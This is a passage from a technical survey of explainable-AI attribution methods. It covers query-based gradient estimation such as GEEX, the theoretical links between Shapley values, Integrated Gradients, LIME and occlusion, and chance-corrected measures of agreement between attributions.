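where n is the number of independent noise draws. To keep the similarity fixed, n must grow in proportion to d. With 150,528 values, the formula gives 0.25 for 10,000 draws and 0.63 for 100,000. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.114 and 0.205 on ImageNet photographs. Their plain estimator keeps the constant, and a real classifier is not linear.

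Adding noise only inside a random rectangular block of the image improves the estimate. The similarity rose to 0.148 with blocks of 50% relative size and to 0.385 with blocks of 10%. However, the guaranteed reduction in variance assumes that each pixel receives noise as often as it would without blocks, which takes ten times as many queries if a block covers a tenth of the image.

Cai and Wunder instead blur the noise, so that neighbouring pixels rise and fall together. This leaves fewer independent directions to tell apart and makes the noise more likely to disturb a whole local pattern. It also changes the formula's expected result to the gradient multiplied by the noise covariance, which amounts to a blurred gradient. Cai and Wunder acknowledge a trade-off between usefulness and correctness, and recommend blurring only for high-dimensional inputs.

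### GEEX estimates gradients along a path

Even an exact gradient can miss an important feature if the score has levelled off. Cai and Wunder illustrate this with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function of a single feature. The standard sigmoid rises from 0.05 at −3 to 0.998 at 6, but its slope at 6 is only 0.002. Explaining log-odds instead of probabilities would fix this case, because the log-odds of a sigmoid are a straight line. It would not help with the redundant pair in the example, whose slopes are zero on any scale.

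Their method, GEEX, combines the noise estimate with the path of Integrated Gradients:

1. Choose a baseline x′ and draw a random position α between 0 and 1.
2. Move to the point x′ + α(x − x′), add noise ε, and query the model once.
3. Multiply the score by ε/σ².
4. Repeat, average the results, and multiply each feature's average by its change from the baseline, xi − xi′.

GEEX spreads single queries along the whole path rather than estimating the gradient thoroughly at a few points, because nearby points have similar gradients and the errors in their estimates average out. On the example, it converges to (0.5, 0.5, 0.3).

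Cai and Wunder tested GEEX with 5,000 queries per image. They used small convolutional networks for the 28 by 28 pixel images in MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and Inception V3 for 299 by 299 pixel photographs from ImageNet. The baseline was an all-zero image for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and a blurred copy of the photograph for ImageNet.

They scored each method by deletion, a test with weaknesses of its own. It removes pixels in order of attribution, largest first, and averages the proportional drop in the model's confidence, so a higher score is better. Replacing pixels with the baseline might favour methods that use the same baseline, so they repeated the test with random Gaussian values. In the table, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad use true gradients, and "raw estimate" is the noise estimate at the input alone:

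| Images and replacement | GEEX | Integrated Gradients | RISE | LIME | SmoothGrad | Raw estimate | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, baseline | 0.947 | 0.943 | 0.910 | 0.865 | 0.884 | 0.883 | 0.309 |
| MNIST, Gaussian | 0.949 | 0.942 | 0.890 | 0.869 | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.370 |
| Fashion-MNIST, baseline | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.893 | 0.817 | 0.840 | 0.838 | 0.357 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Gaussian | 0.936 | 0.922 | 0.871 | 0.809 | 0.834 | 0.834 | 0.429 |
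| ImageNet, baseline | 0.795 | 0.881 | 0.766 | 0.693 | 0.378 | 0.381 | 0.400 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian | 0.906 | 0.916 | 0.870 | 0.884 | 0.856 | 0.729 | 0.743 |

GEEX scores highest of the query-only methods in every row. On the small images it also scores 0.003 to 0.014 higher than Integrated Gradients, which Cai and Wunder attribute to GEEX's smoother coverage of the path. On ImageNet it scores lower than Integrated Gradients, but the gap narrows as the number of queries increases.

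The raw estimate scores below random order in both ImageNet rows, probably for different reasons. With the blurred baseline, SmoothGrad also scores below random, so more queries would not have fixed the problem. This fits Cai and Wunder's explanation that slopes at the input miss features whose effect has levelled off. With Gaussian replacement, SmoothGrad reaches 0.856 and the raw estimate only 0.729, which suggests that sampling noise caused much of the raw estimate's low score.

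Zhang and colleagues ran similar tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers. They ran four gradient-based methods with true gradients and again with estimated ones, and the estimates scored better every time. For ResNet-18, Integrated Gradients had a deletion score (lower is better) of 11.9 with true gradients and 10.3 with estimates. They suggest that the noise in the estimates has a useful smoothing effect. But the estimated gradients had low similarity to the true ones, so these scores are poor evidence that an estimate has recovered the gradient.

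### Trees and bare labels have no useful slope

A decision tree's score is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Suppose a loan model returns 1 for incomes above $50,000 and 0 otherwise, and an applicant earns $52,000. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients attributions for income are all zero, even though income decides the outcome.

The noise estimate does not converge to zero here, because Stein's lemma fails for a score that jumps. It converges to the slope of the smoothed score, which depends on the width of the noise:

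| Standard deviation of the noise | Slope per $1,000 of income |
|---|---|
| $500 | 0.0003 |
| $1,000 | 0.054 |
| $5,000 | 0.074 |
| $20,000 | 0.020 |

For tree models, then, the noise width is part of the attribution's definition and should be reported with it. The width also affects completeness. Cai and Wunder present GEEX as applicable in principle to any model, but they assume a differentiable score when they argue that its values add up to the change in score. At a fixed width, the values add up to the rise in the smoothed score. With a baseline income of $30,000, that rise is 0.98 for noise of $1,000 and 0.66 for noise of $5,000, while the actual score rises by 1.

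Idé and Abe applied estimated gradients to a random forest and to gradient-boosted trees. For the random forest they used a relatively large step, typically about one standard deviation of each column, which can cross the thresholds where a tree's score jumps. Averaged finite differences are risky on trees because a tiny step can cross a threshold very close to the input, and dividing the jump by that step gives an enormous slope.

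An interface that returns only a label poses the same problem. If each noisy copy scores 1 when it keeps the original label and 0 otherwise, the smoothed score is the share of copies that keep the label. When every copy keeps it, the estimate from mirrored pairs is exactly zero for every feature. The investigator needs either noise wide enough to change some labels or a more graded score, such as the distance between classes that Zhang and colleagues use.

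Zhang and colleagues also estimated gradients for GPT-Vision, a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that answered questions about images in text. When asked a question about speed, the model wrongly picked the left of two cars, and the map highlighted that car. The map supports the claim that changes to the left car affected the answer most, but not their broader conclusion that the model could not understand speed from the image. The map for a photograph of many sheep missed some of them.

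### Text needs a continuous stand-in

Adding 0.1 to a word has no meaning. Language models turn words into lists of numbers and have gradients with respect to those numbers, but a text interface doesn't accept them as input.

One way around this is to give each word i a probability pi of staying in the prompt. The average score F(p) over random deletions is then a smooth function of the probabilities, even though each prompt contains only whole words. The log-likelihood trick works as before, with coin flips in place of normal noise:

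∂F/∂pi = E[ v(z) · (zi − pi) / ( pi(1 − pi) ) ]

Here z is a random mask and v(z) is its score. In the running example, F(p) = p1 + p2 − p1·p2 + 0.3·p3, which has the same form as f. Averaging the slope of F with respect to each probability as all three rise together from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley values, (0.5, 0.5, 0.3).

In *GEFA*, Cai, Ardoin and Wunder (2025) extend GEEX to any type of input by estimating gradients in a proxy space instead of the input space. They show that the method gives unbiased estimates of Shapley values, and report better explanations than traditional Shapley sampling, which they say can waste information. When the proxy is deletion probabilities, a gradient method uses the same queries as a masking method and differs only in how it combines the scores.

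### Later methods use realistic variants or a trained explainer

For images, FreeMCG replaces random noise with realistic variants of the input (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2024, *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI*). It makes each variant by adding noise to the image and removing it in one step with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. It then computes how each pixel varies with the classifier's scores across the variants. The result approximates the gradient multiplied by the covariance of the variants, which suppresses directions that would make the image look unnatural.

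Removing pixels in the order of FreeMCG's attributions lowered the predictions of ResNet-50 classifiers faster than following the attributions of three methods that use true gradients, including Integrated Gradients. Kim and colleagues used SHAP as the reference for the steepest achievable decline, so the result does not show an advantage over Shapley methods. FreeMCG also needs a diffusion model trained on similar images, which an investigator may not have for a specialised dataset.

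*Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (Pan, Moniz and Chawla) reduces the computation needed per input by training a separate model to produce attributions. This explainer is trained with policy gradients, which apply the log-likelihood trick to its own parameters. Most of the computation then happens during training, so the approach suits someone who needs explanations for many inputs to the same model.

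An investigator who cannot query the model may still have a table of past inputs and predictions. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) adapts Integrated Gradients to work from such a table. The method builds on cohort Shapley, which compares records that share feature values instead of running the model on altered inputs. Exact cohort Shapley requires computation that grows exponentially with the number of features, while the adapted method's computation grows in proportion to the number of records times the number of features.

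## Which methods should agree in theory?

In the three-feature example, occlusion, the gradient and SmoothGrad give (0, 0, 0.3), while equal-weight LIME, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give (0.5, 0.5, 0.3). The model, input and score are the same, and there is no sampling error, so the difference must come from how the methods are defined. For some classes of model, methods with different definitions provably give the same attributions.

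### Eight methods as linear approximations

Han and colleagues describe eight methods as versions of one procedure, which they call local function approximation. It perturbs the input x with random noise ξ, compares the model f with a simpler model g at the perturbed inputs, and keeps the g that fits best on average:

g* = the g in G that minimises E[ ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from Z

Here G is the set of simple models allowed, and all eight methods use linear models. Z is the noise distribution, or neighbourhood, and the loss ℓ measures the misfit between f and g. The coefficients of g* are the attribution. Two losses cover all eight methods. Squared error compares the scores of f and g, and gradient matching compares their slopes.

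| Method | Perturbed inputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | input plus normal noise, as the noise shrinks to zero | gradient matching |
| SmoothGrad | input plus normal noise | gradient matching |
| Continuous LIME | input plus normal noise | squared error |
| Gradient times input | input multiplied by a random number just below 1 | gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | input multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1 | gradient matching |
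| LIME | masked inputs, weighted by closeness to the input | squared error |
| KernelSHAP | masked inputs with Shapley weights | squared error |
| Occlusion | inputs with one feature absent | squared error |

Occlusion fits the scheme only loosely. Its linear model approximates the drops in score rather than the scores, and with one coefficient per drop the fit is always perfect. The masking methods are also "local" only in a loose sense. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) reports that, for ImageNet photographs, LIME's samples lie about 70% as far from the original as an all-zero image does. The paper's framework is similar to this one and also covers LIME, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and the gradient.

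### On an additive model, the masking methods agree

A model is additive if its score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, f1(x1) + … + fd(xd). *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) shows that only one attribution of such a model satisfies three conditions: the contributions add up to the change in score, a feature the model ignores gets zero, and the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions. This attribution gives feature i the value fi(xi) − fi(xi′), where xi′ is the feature's baseline value.

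Shapley values and Integrated Gradients satisfy all three conditions. Occlusion and LIME don't always satisfy the first, but on an additive model they give the same values anyway, because removing feature i changes the score by the same amount whichever other features are present. (For LIME, this assumes a plain fit to the masks, without feature selection or shrinkage.)

Gradient methods agree with the masking methods only if the model is linear and each slope is multiplied by the feature's change from the baseline, so that the units match. For 2·x1 + x2 at the input (1, 4), with a baseline of zero, the gradient is (2, 1) and the masking methods give (2, 4), so they rank the features in opposite orders. Multiplying by the changes turns (2, 1) into (2, 4). This conversion fails on a curved model, even an additive one. For x1² + 1.5·x2 at (1, 1), both features have changed by 1, so multiplying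 leaves the gradient at (2, 1.5), but the masking methods give (1, 1.5).

Whether a model is additive can depend on the score used. A logistic regression is additive in log-odds but not in probability. Suppose the log-odds are −2 + 3·x1 + 3·x2, and both features go from 0 to 1. In log-odds, occlusion and the Shapley value both give each feature 3. In probability, occlusion gives each feature 0.25 and the Shapley value gives 0.43. An investigator who gets full probabilities from the interface can remove this disagreement by converting them to log-odds.

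### SmoothGrad equals LIME with continuous noise

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that SmoothGrad and continuous LIME have the same expected result. Let a be the input plus normal noise with covariance matrix Σ. Both methods then converge to

Σ⁻¹ · cov(a, f(a))

where cov(a, f(a)) lists the covariance of the score with each feature. The proof has two halves:

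1. Continuous LIME fits a straight line to the noisy scores by least squares. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives the usual regression slope, Σ⁻¹ · cov(a, f(a)).
2. Stein's lemma states that cov(a, f(a)) = Σ · E[∇f(a)]. Multiplying both sides by Σ⁻¹ leaves E[∇f(a)], which is SmoothGrad.

Agarwal and colleagues checked the result on small neural networks trained on three datasets with 2, 11 and 15 features. The distance between the two attributions levelled off near zero after about 100 perturbed inputs, far fewer than the theoretical bounds require. The bound for SmoothGrad grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while the bound for continuous LIME grows slightly faster than linearly. SmoothGrad's smaller bound doesn't help when a model can only be queried, because it assumes access to true gradients.

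The equivalence does not extend to the LIME that most people run, because Continuous LIME has no masks, distance weights, binning or feature selection. In the three-feature example, Continuous LIME agrees with SmoothGrad but not with equal-weight LIME. The equivalence also requires a score without jumps, so it fails for the loan model that approves incomes above $50,000.

### Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree on multilinear functions

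KernelSHAP gives the Shapley value when it is fitted exactly to every mask. The Shapley value depends only on the scores of masked inputs. Integrated Gradients depends on the scores along the straight line between baseline and input, so whether it agrees with the Shapley value depends on the model.

Sun and Sundararajan settle when the two agree for a single baseline. They prove that Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value coincide for every choice of baseline and input if and only if the model is the sum of a multilinear function and an additive one. A multilinear function is a sum of products in which no feature appears more than once per product, such as x1 + x2 − x1·x2 + 0.3·x3. (The paper calls the two methods Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik, after their origins in economics.)

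One direction is easy to check. Let z1, …, zd run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A multilinear function is then a sum of products of z's, and it is enough to look at one product of s features, z1·z2·…·zs:

- On the straight line every z equals α, so the slope in z1 is α^(s−1). Its average over the path is 1/s.
- When features enter one at a time, the product stays at 0 until the last of the s features enters. Each is last in 1/s of the orders, so its Shapley value is also 1/s.

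For the additive part, both methods give fi(xi) − fi(xi′).

Sun and Sundararajan illustrate the problem with a firm's spending, which is the amount bought times the price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86. Multiplying each feature's change by its slope at the final values gives 18 for the amount, 82.5 for the price and 30 for the rate, for a total of 130.5. Because the function is multilinear, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

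Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can disagree when a feature is squared. For x1²·x2 at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (2/3, 1/3) and the Shapley value gives (1/2, 1/2). The Shapley value depends only on the function's values at the corners, where x1² equals x1, so the curve between them doesn't affect it. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) explains the difference geometrically for two features. The difference in credit between two paths from baseline to input is proportional to the area between them, weighted by the mixed slope ∂²f/∂x1∂x2. If that slope is constant, the areas on the two sides of the straight line cancel and the two methods agree.

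Neural networks are rarely multilinear in their inputs, so the two methods usually differ on them. The methods can still agree on a particular input by symmetry, as they do for x1²·x2² at (1, 1). Agreement on one input therefore does not show that a model is multilinear.

### Interactions separate the masking methods

Occlusion, LIME and the Shapley value can all use the same masked scores and still disagree. The reason is interaction, which is the part of the score that belongs to a group of features jointly. For a group S it is

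Δ(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(L)

where L runs over all subsets of S, including the empty set and S itself. For x1 and x2 in the example this gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Each feature adds 1 alone, and having both takes 1 away again.

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, prove a theorem that covers the effect of adding feature i alone to the baseline, the Shapley value, and occlusion, which is the effect of removing i from the complete input. If two of these attributions remove features in the same way, their difference for i is a weighted sum of the interactions that include i.

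LIME follows the same pattern. Tan and colleagues show that LIME's distance weights are equivalent to keeping each feature independently with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)), where σ is the kernel width. Without shrinkage, a feature's coefficient is its average effect when each other feature is present with probability p. If the weights are equal, p = 1/2 and the coefficient is the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that gives every combination of the other features equal weight (Sarpong and Commey). The Shapley value averages the same effect over all values of p from 0 to 1.

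| Attribution | Chance that each other feature is present | Weight on an interaction of s features | One of two redundant features | One of three redundant features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the feature to the baseline | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| LIME, equal weights | 1/2 | 1/2^(s−1) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value | averaged from 0 to 1 | 1/s | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| LIME, kernel width 1 | 0.73 | 0.73^(s−1) | 0.27 | 0.07 |
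| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This explains the two groups in the example. Occlusion changes one feature while its redundant partner is still in place, and the partner compensates for the change. The gradient and SmoothGrad also stay near the input, where the partner is present. Changing x1 does affect the score when the partner is absent, as in many of the masks used by Shapley values and equal-weight LIME, or only partly present, as at points along the Integrated Gradients path.

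Equal-weight LIME and the Shapley value agree in the example because both give half of a two-feature interaction to each feature. They differ when three or more features interact. Let the score be 1 if any of x1, x2 and x3 is present, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value of each feature is 1/3, because only the first feature to enter changes the score, and each enters first in a third of the orders. Adding x1 changes the score only if x2 and x3 are both absent, which happens in one of their four combinations, so its coefficient in the linear fit is 1/4.

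With an independent fourth feature worth 0.3, the methods also disagree about ranking. The Shapley value ranks the three redundant features first, at 0.33 each, while equal-weight LIME ranks the fourth feature first. With m redundant features, the Shapley value gives each 1/m and equal-weight LIME gives each 1/2^(m−1). If ten sentences of a prompt state the same fact, these values are 0.1 and 0.002. Someone looking for every sentence that could support the answer would probably miss all ten with LIME or occlusion. But occlusion is the right way to find out whether deleting any single sentence would change the answer.

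### The no free lunch theorem

Han and colleagues also prove that no single linear explanation fits a non-linear model everywhere. Their theorem uses the distance between the model and the set of simple models:

d(f, G) = the smallest value, over all g in G, of the largest loss over all inputs

If an explanation has a loss of at most ε throughout one neighbourhood of x, then by the theorem its largest loss in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G). Han and colleagues prove this by finding the input where the explanation fits worst and using the straight line from x to that input as the second neighbourhood.

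In the example, the linear model that matches occlusion is 1 + 0.3·x3. It is exact for the complete input and for all three inputs with one feature missing, but at the baseline it gives 1 instead of 0. Equal-weight LIME is off by 0.25 on every mask, which is the smallest worst-case error any linear model can have here.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The second neighbourhood may consist of inputs that the model would never meet in use. The guarantee concerns only the largest loss, so the explanation could fit most of that neighbourhood well and fail only at the far end. If the model is linear, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem also doesn't imply that all methods are equally good. Once the investigator has chosen a neighbourhood and a loss, they determine the best linear explanation, so the theorem is mainly a reason to choose them deliberately.

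### The model-recovery test favours gradient methods by its choice of units

Han and colleagues propose a test for choosing a method, which they call model recovery. A method passes if, when the model is linear, it returns the model's coefficients. For continuous features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and continuous LIME pass. Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion fail because they return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the methods that pass for continuous data and masking methods for binary data.

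This is a weak reason to prefer the gradient methods. A feature's coefficient times its value is its contribution relative to a baseline of zero, which is often what people want from an attribution. Han and colleagues acknowledge that Integrated Gradients would pass with a small change to the loss, which amounts to leaving out the multiplication by the input. The test also uses linear models, on which the methods differ only in units, so it can't show which method handles interactions better.

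A second, stronger argument against masks on continuous data is that they can miss even large changes in the score between the baseline and the input. If the model is sin(w·x) and w·x is a multiple of π, the score is zero both with the feature present and with it set to a baseline of zero, so masks would show no effect.

Han and colleagues ran three experiments on tables of life expectancy (20 features) and home-equity loans (24 features). They explained 100 test inputs for each model, using linear or logistic regressions and small neural networks:

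- In the first, they compared standard implementations of seven methods with versions built from the framework. The matching pairs were the most similar. SmoothGrad and the gradient formed one cluster, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input formed another.
- In the second, the methods passed or failed the recovery test as the theory predicts.
- In the third, they perturbed the features that each method ranked lowest, which should barely change the prediction. The masking and path methods did best when the perturbation set features to zero, and SmoothGrad and the gradient did best when it added normal noise.

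The third result matters for anyone who evaluates attributions, because the type of perturbation in the test largely decided which methods won.

The second cluster in the first experiment puts occlusion next to KernelSHAP, probably because interactions between features were weak. The theory predicts that the masking methods will agree in that case. The networks were barely better than linear models: on the loan data they reached 75% accuracy, compared with 74% for logistic regression, and on life expectancy their squared error was about a sixth lower than a linear model's. The clusters may not carry over to models with strong interactions.

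### When disagreement says something about the model

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that methods disagree mainly because they measure effects differently, not because some explanations are better than others. Sarpong and Commey go further in their 2026 survey, proposing as a principle that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function (the rule that gives each mask its score), a baseline, a path and a distribution of perturbations. To the extent that these choices differ, they attribute the disagreement to the choices rather than the model.

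The principle is sound for value functions and baselines. Changing the baseline changes the attribution even for a linear model, so the difference may have nothing to do with how the model combines features. Changing the value function can have the same effect when features are correlated. Herbinger and colleagues use the function 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4, in which x4 tends to be high when x3 is high. If the replacement values don't preserve this correlation, the effect of x4 alone is 2·x4. If they do, it also includes the expected value of x3 given x4. The extra term comes from the correlation in the data, since x3 and x4 do not interact in the model.

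For paths and perturbations, the principle is too strict. Occlusion and the Shapley value can share a value function and a baseline and differ only in how they weight the masks. Any difference between their attributions is then due to interactions between features in the model. In the example, occlusion gives x1 zero and the Shapley value gives it 0.5, so x1 must interact with another feature. Similarly, if Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value differ for the same baseline, the model cannot be the sum of a multilinear and an additive function. Taken literally, the principle would leave almost nothing to learn from disagreement, because two query-only methods that share all four choices should differ only through approximation error.

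Herbinger and colleagues compared each feature's effect for individual inputs with its average effect in a model of hourly bicycle rentals, using the same replacement values for both. They then split the data into regions chosen to reduce the disagreement. For a gradient-boosted tree model, one split reduced it to 30% of its original size, and three levels of splits reduced it to 4%. Much of the disagreement arose because the model had learned that the effect of the hour depended on whether it was a working day. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days.

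Sarpong and Commey's practical advice fits the theory better than their principle does. They recommend that researchers, before reporting that two methods disagree, check that both explain the same score with the same features, compare their value functions and baselines, and measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget. These checks don't require the two methods to use the same path or the same masks. Any disagreement that remains is probably due to interactions or curvature in the model.

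## How is disagreement between two attributions measured?

Different measures of agreement can give very different results for the same pair of attributions. In *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, Burger, Walter and Le (2024) replaced two words in a short description of symptoms and compared LIME's word lists before and after. Agreement between the two lists ranged from 0.10 to 0.90 across nine similarity measures. The right measure depends on how people will use the attributions. For example, a bank that tells applicants the three main reasons for a refusal needs methods that pick the same three features, and the order of the rest hardly matters.

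Attributions A and B below explain the same score. The ranks are based on absolute value, so a large negative attribution ranks high.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.30 | 0.03 |
| Rank in A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank in B | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

### Six measures based on ranks and signs

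Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, define six measures. They based them on interviews with data scientists, nearly all of whom considered raw values from different methods not directly comparable. Four of the measures look only at the top-k features, here with k = 3:

- Feature agreement is the number of features in both top-k sets, divided by k. A's top three are features 1, 2 and 3, and B's are 2, 4 and 1. They share two, so the value is 2/3.
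- Rank agreement is the fraction of the top k positions that hold the same feature in both lists. No position matches, so it is 0.
- Sign agreement counts the shared top-k features that also have the same sign, again divided by k. Feature 1 is positive in both, but feature 2 changes sign, so the value is 1/3.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same feature, position and sign, so it is also 0.

The other two measures compare how the two attributions rank a chosen set of features. The set can include every feature or only the few that the investigator cares about, such as salary and credit score.

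- Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, 1 − 6·Σδi² / (d(d² − 1)), where δi is the difference between feature i's two ranks. The differences here are 2, 1, 2, 2 and 1 in size, and their squares add up to 14. The coefficient is 1 − 84/120 = 0.3.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of feature pairs that both attributions put in the same order. Five features form ten pairs, and A and B order six of them the same way, so the value is 0.6.

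### Kendall's tau, cosine similarity and distance

Kendall's tau is the number of feature pairs that the two attributions rank in the same order minus the number they rank in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. In the example it is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise rank agreement minus 1, so reporting both adds no information.

The name doesn't always refer to this formula. Burger and colleagues label their lowest result, 0.10, "Kendall", but their formula counts the positions at which two lists have different words, which is closer to rank agreement over the whole list. Of the six leading words in their example, only "heartburn" kept its position.

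Cosine similarity uses the values themselves. It is the sum of the products Ai·Bi, divided by the lengths of the two lists:

cos(A, B) = Σ Ai·Bi / ( √ΣAi² · √ΣBi² )

Cosine similarity measures whether two attributions point in the same direction, regardless of their overall scale. For A and B it is −0.02, because their agreement on feature 1 and disagreement on feature 2 almost cancel.

Distance measures how much attribution would have to change to turn one list into the other. The investigator first divides each list by the sum of its absolute values, as in Patel's comparison of LIME and KernelSHAP. The distance is then half the sum of the absolute differences, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1. For A and B it is 0.72, and feature 2 accounts for nearly half of that. If both lists are instead scaled to Euclidean length 1, the Euclidean distance between them equals √(2 − 2·cos(A, B)), so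 it adds no information beyond cosine similarity.

### A feature agreement of 2/3 can be little better than chance

If B's ranking were a random order unrelated to A's, each of A's top k features would have probability k/d of landing in B's top k. The expected number of shared features would be k²/d, and dividing by k gives an expected feature agreement of k/d. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, derives the same expected overlap from the hypergeometric distribution.

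In the example, the overlap expected by chance is k/d = 3/5 = 0.6, so the observed 2/3 is only slightly above it. Of the ten sets of three features that B could have picked, one shares all three features with A's set, six share two, and three share one, the minimum possible. A random ranking would score at least 2/3 seven times out of ten.

Chance agreement affects published results too. Krishna and colleagues report feature agreement with k = 5 for COMPAS, a seven-feature dataset about criminal defendants. Two random rankings would score 5/7 = 0.71 on average, and no two rankings can score below 0.6.

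If B ranks the features at random, it has the same feature as A at a given position with probability 1/d, so the expected rank agreement is 1/d. Any pair of features has an even chance of being in the same order, so pairwise agreement averages 1/2, and Spearman's coefficient and tau average 0. If each sign were also equally likely to be positive or negative, the expected sign agreement would be half the expected feature agreement.

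| Measure | What it tests | Value for A and B | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | same features in the top k | 0.67 | k/d = 0.60 |
| Rank agreement | same features in the same top-k positions | 0 | 1/d = 0.20 |
| Sign agreement | same top-k features with the same sign | 0.33 | k/(2d) = 0.30 |
| Signed rank agreement | same feature, position and sign | 0 | 1/(2d) = 0.10 |
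| Spearman's coefficient | similar order overall | 0.30 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | same order within pairs | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Kendall's tau | same order within pairs, corrected for chance | 0.20 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity | same direction, regardless of scale | −0.02 | 0.11 |
| Distance after normalisation | similar share for each feature | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Cosine similarity and distance have no general chance level, so the last two entries are averages over all ways of shuffling B's values among the features. Shuffling works for any measure and keeps the actual mix of signs, which is more realistic than choosing signs by coin flip. It also requires no further queries to the model.

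None of the nine values shows clear opposition or much more agreement than expected by chance. Even the rank agreement of 0 is unremarkable, since 53% of random orderings would give the same result.

Kuncheva corrects for chance by subtracting the expected overlap and rescaling, so that 0 means chance and 1 means identical sets:

(observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

For the feature agreement above, this gives (0.67 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.17. The same correction turns pairwise rank agreement into Kendall's tau.

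Two methods that explain the same model should agree more than they would by chance. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use a stricter reference that treats both rankings as noisy copies of one shared ranking. A copy's probability is multiplied by a factor q for every pair of features it puts out of order. They tried q between 0.3 and 0.5 because values near 0.4 matched the variation they had observed. Disagreement above this reference is therefore larger than is typical, but the reference can't show how much disagreement is acceptable.

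### The choice of k can decide the result

Feature agreement tends to rise with k even if the rankings are unrelated, and it always reaches 1 when k includes every feature. For A and B:

| k | Shared features | Feature agreement | Expected by chance | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.25 |

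Agreement is highest in the table at k = 4, but the corrected value there is one of the two lowest. Results at different k, or for inputs with different numbers of features, are comparable only after the correction.

Some papers instead use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number of features in either set. If two top-3 sets share two features, the index is 2/4 = 0.5. At a fixed k, the Jaccard index equals F/(2 − F), where F is feature agreement, so the two measures contain the same information. A Jaccard index of 0.5 in one paper therefore describes the same overlap as a feature agreement of 0.67 in another.

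Rank-biased overlap avoids a single cut-off. It computes the overlaps of the top one, the top two and so on, and averages them with weights that shrink by a factor of p at each step. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) prefers it to Kendall's and Spearman's measures for text, partly because it gives more weight to the top of the list. But p has to be chosen, just as k does, and this measure isn't corrected for chance either. With p = 0.8, the value Hwang and colleagues use for five features, A and B score 0.65, while unrelated rankings average 0.67.

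### Choosing k from the attribution itself

A fixed k can also include one feature and leave out another with a nearly equal score, or include features with scores close to zero. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) set k separately for each attribution. They select a word if its score is higher than the scores of the words on either side and above the sentence's average. In a sentence with scores (0.1, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1), the average is 0.28, so the rule selects the second and fifth words. A fixed k of 2 would select the second and third.

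The rule skips the 0.5 because it treats neighbouring words as part of one signal. That makes sense for a phrase like "a man in a suit", but not for a table, where the order of the columns is arbitrary.

Kamp and colleagues tested six methods on a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. On average, the rule selected 4.5 words for one Shapley method and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients. Human annotators had highlighted about 4. To compare methods, Kamp and colleagues compute the fraction of methods that select each word, then average it over the words that at least one method selects. With two methods, this measure can't fall below 1/2, even if the methods select no words in common.

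Compared with a fixed k of 4, the rule raised agreement by only 0.02 for gradient times input and 0.01 for Integrated Gradients, and it did not improve on a fixed k above 5. Larger sets could explain gains this small. For a 21-word text, the average length in the data, a random set of five words and a random set of seven score about 0.03 higher on this measure than two random sets of four.

Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, provide a chance correction that allows sets of different sizes:

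Φ = 1 − [ (1/d) · Σ si² ] / [ (k̄/d) · (1 − k̄/d) ]

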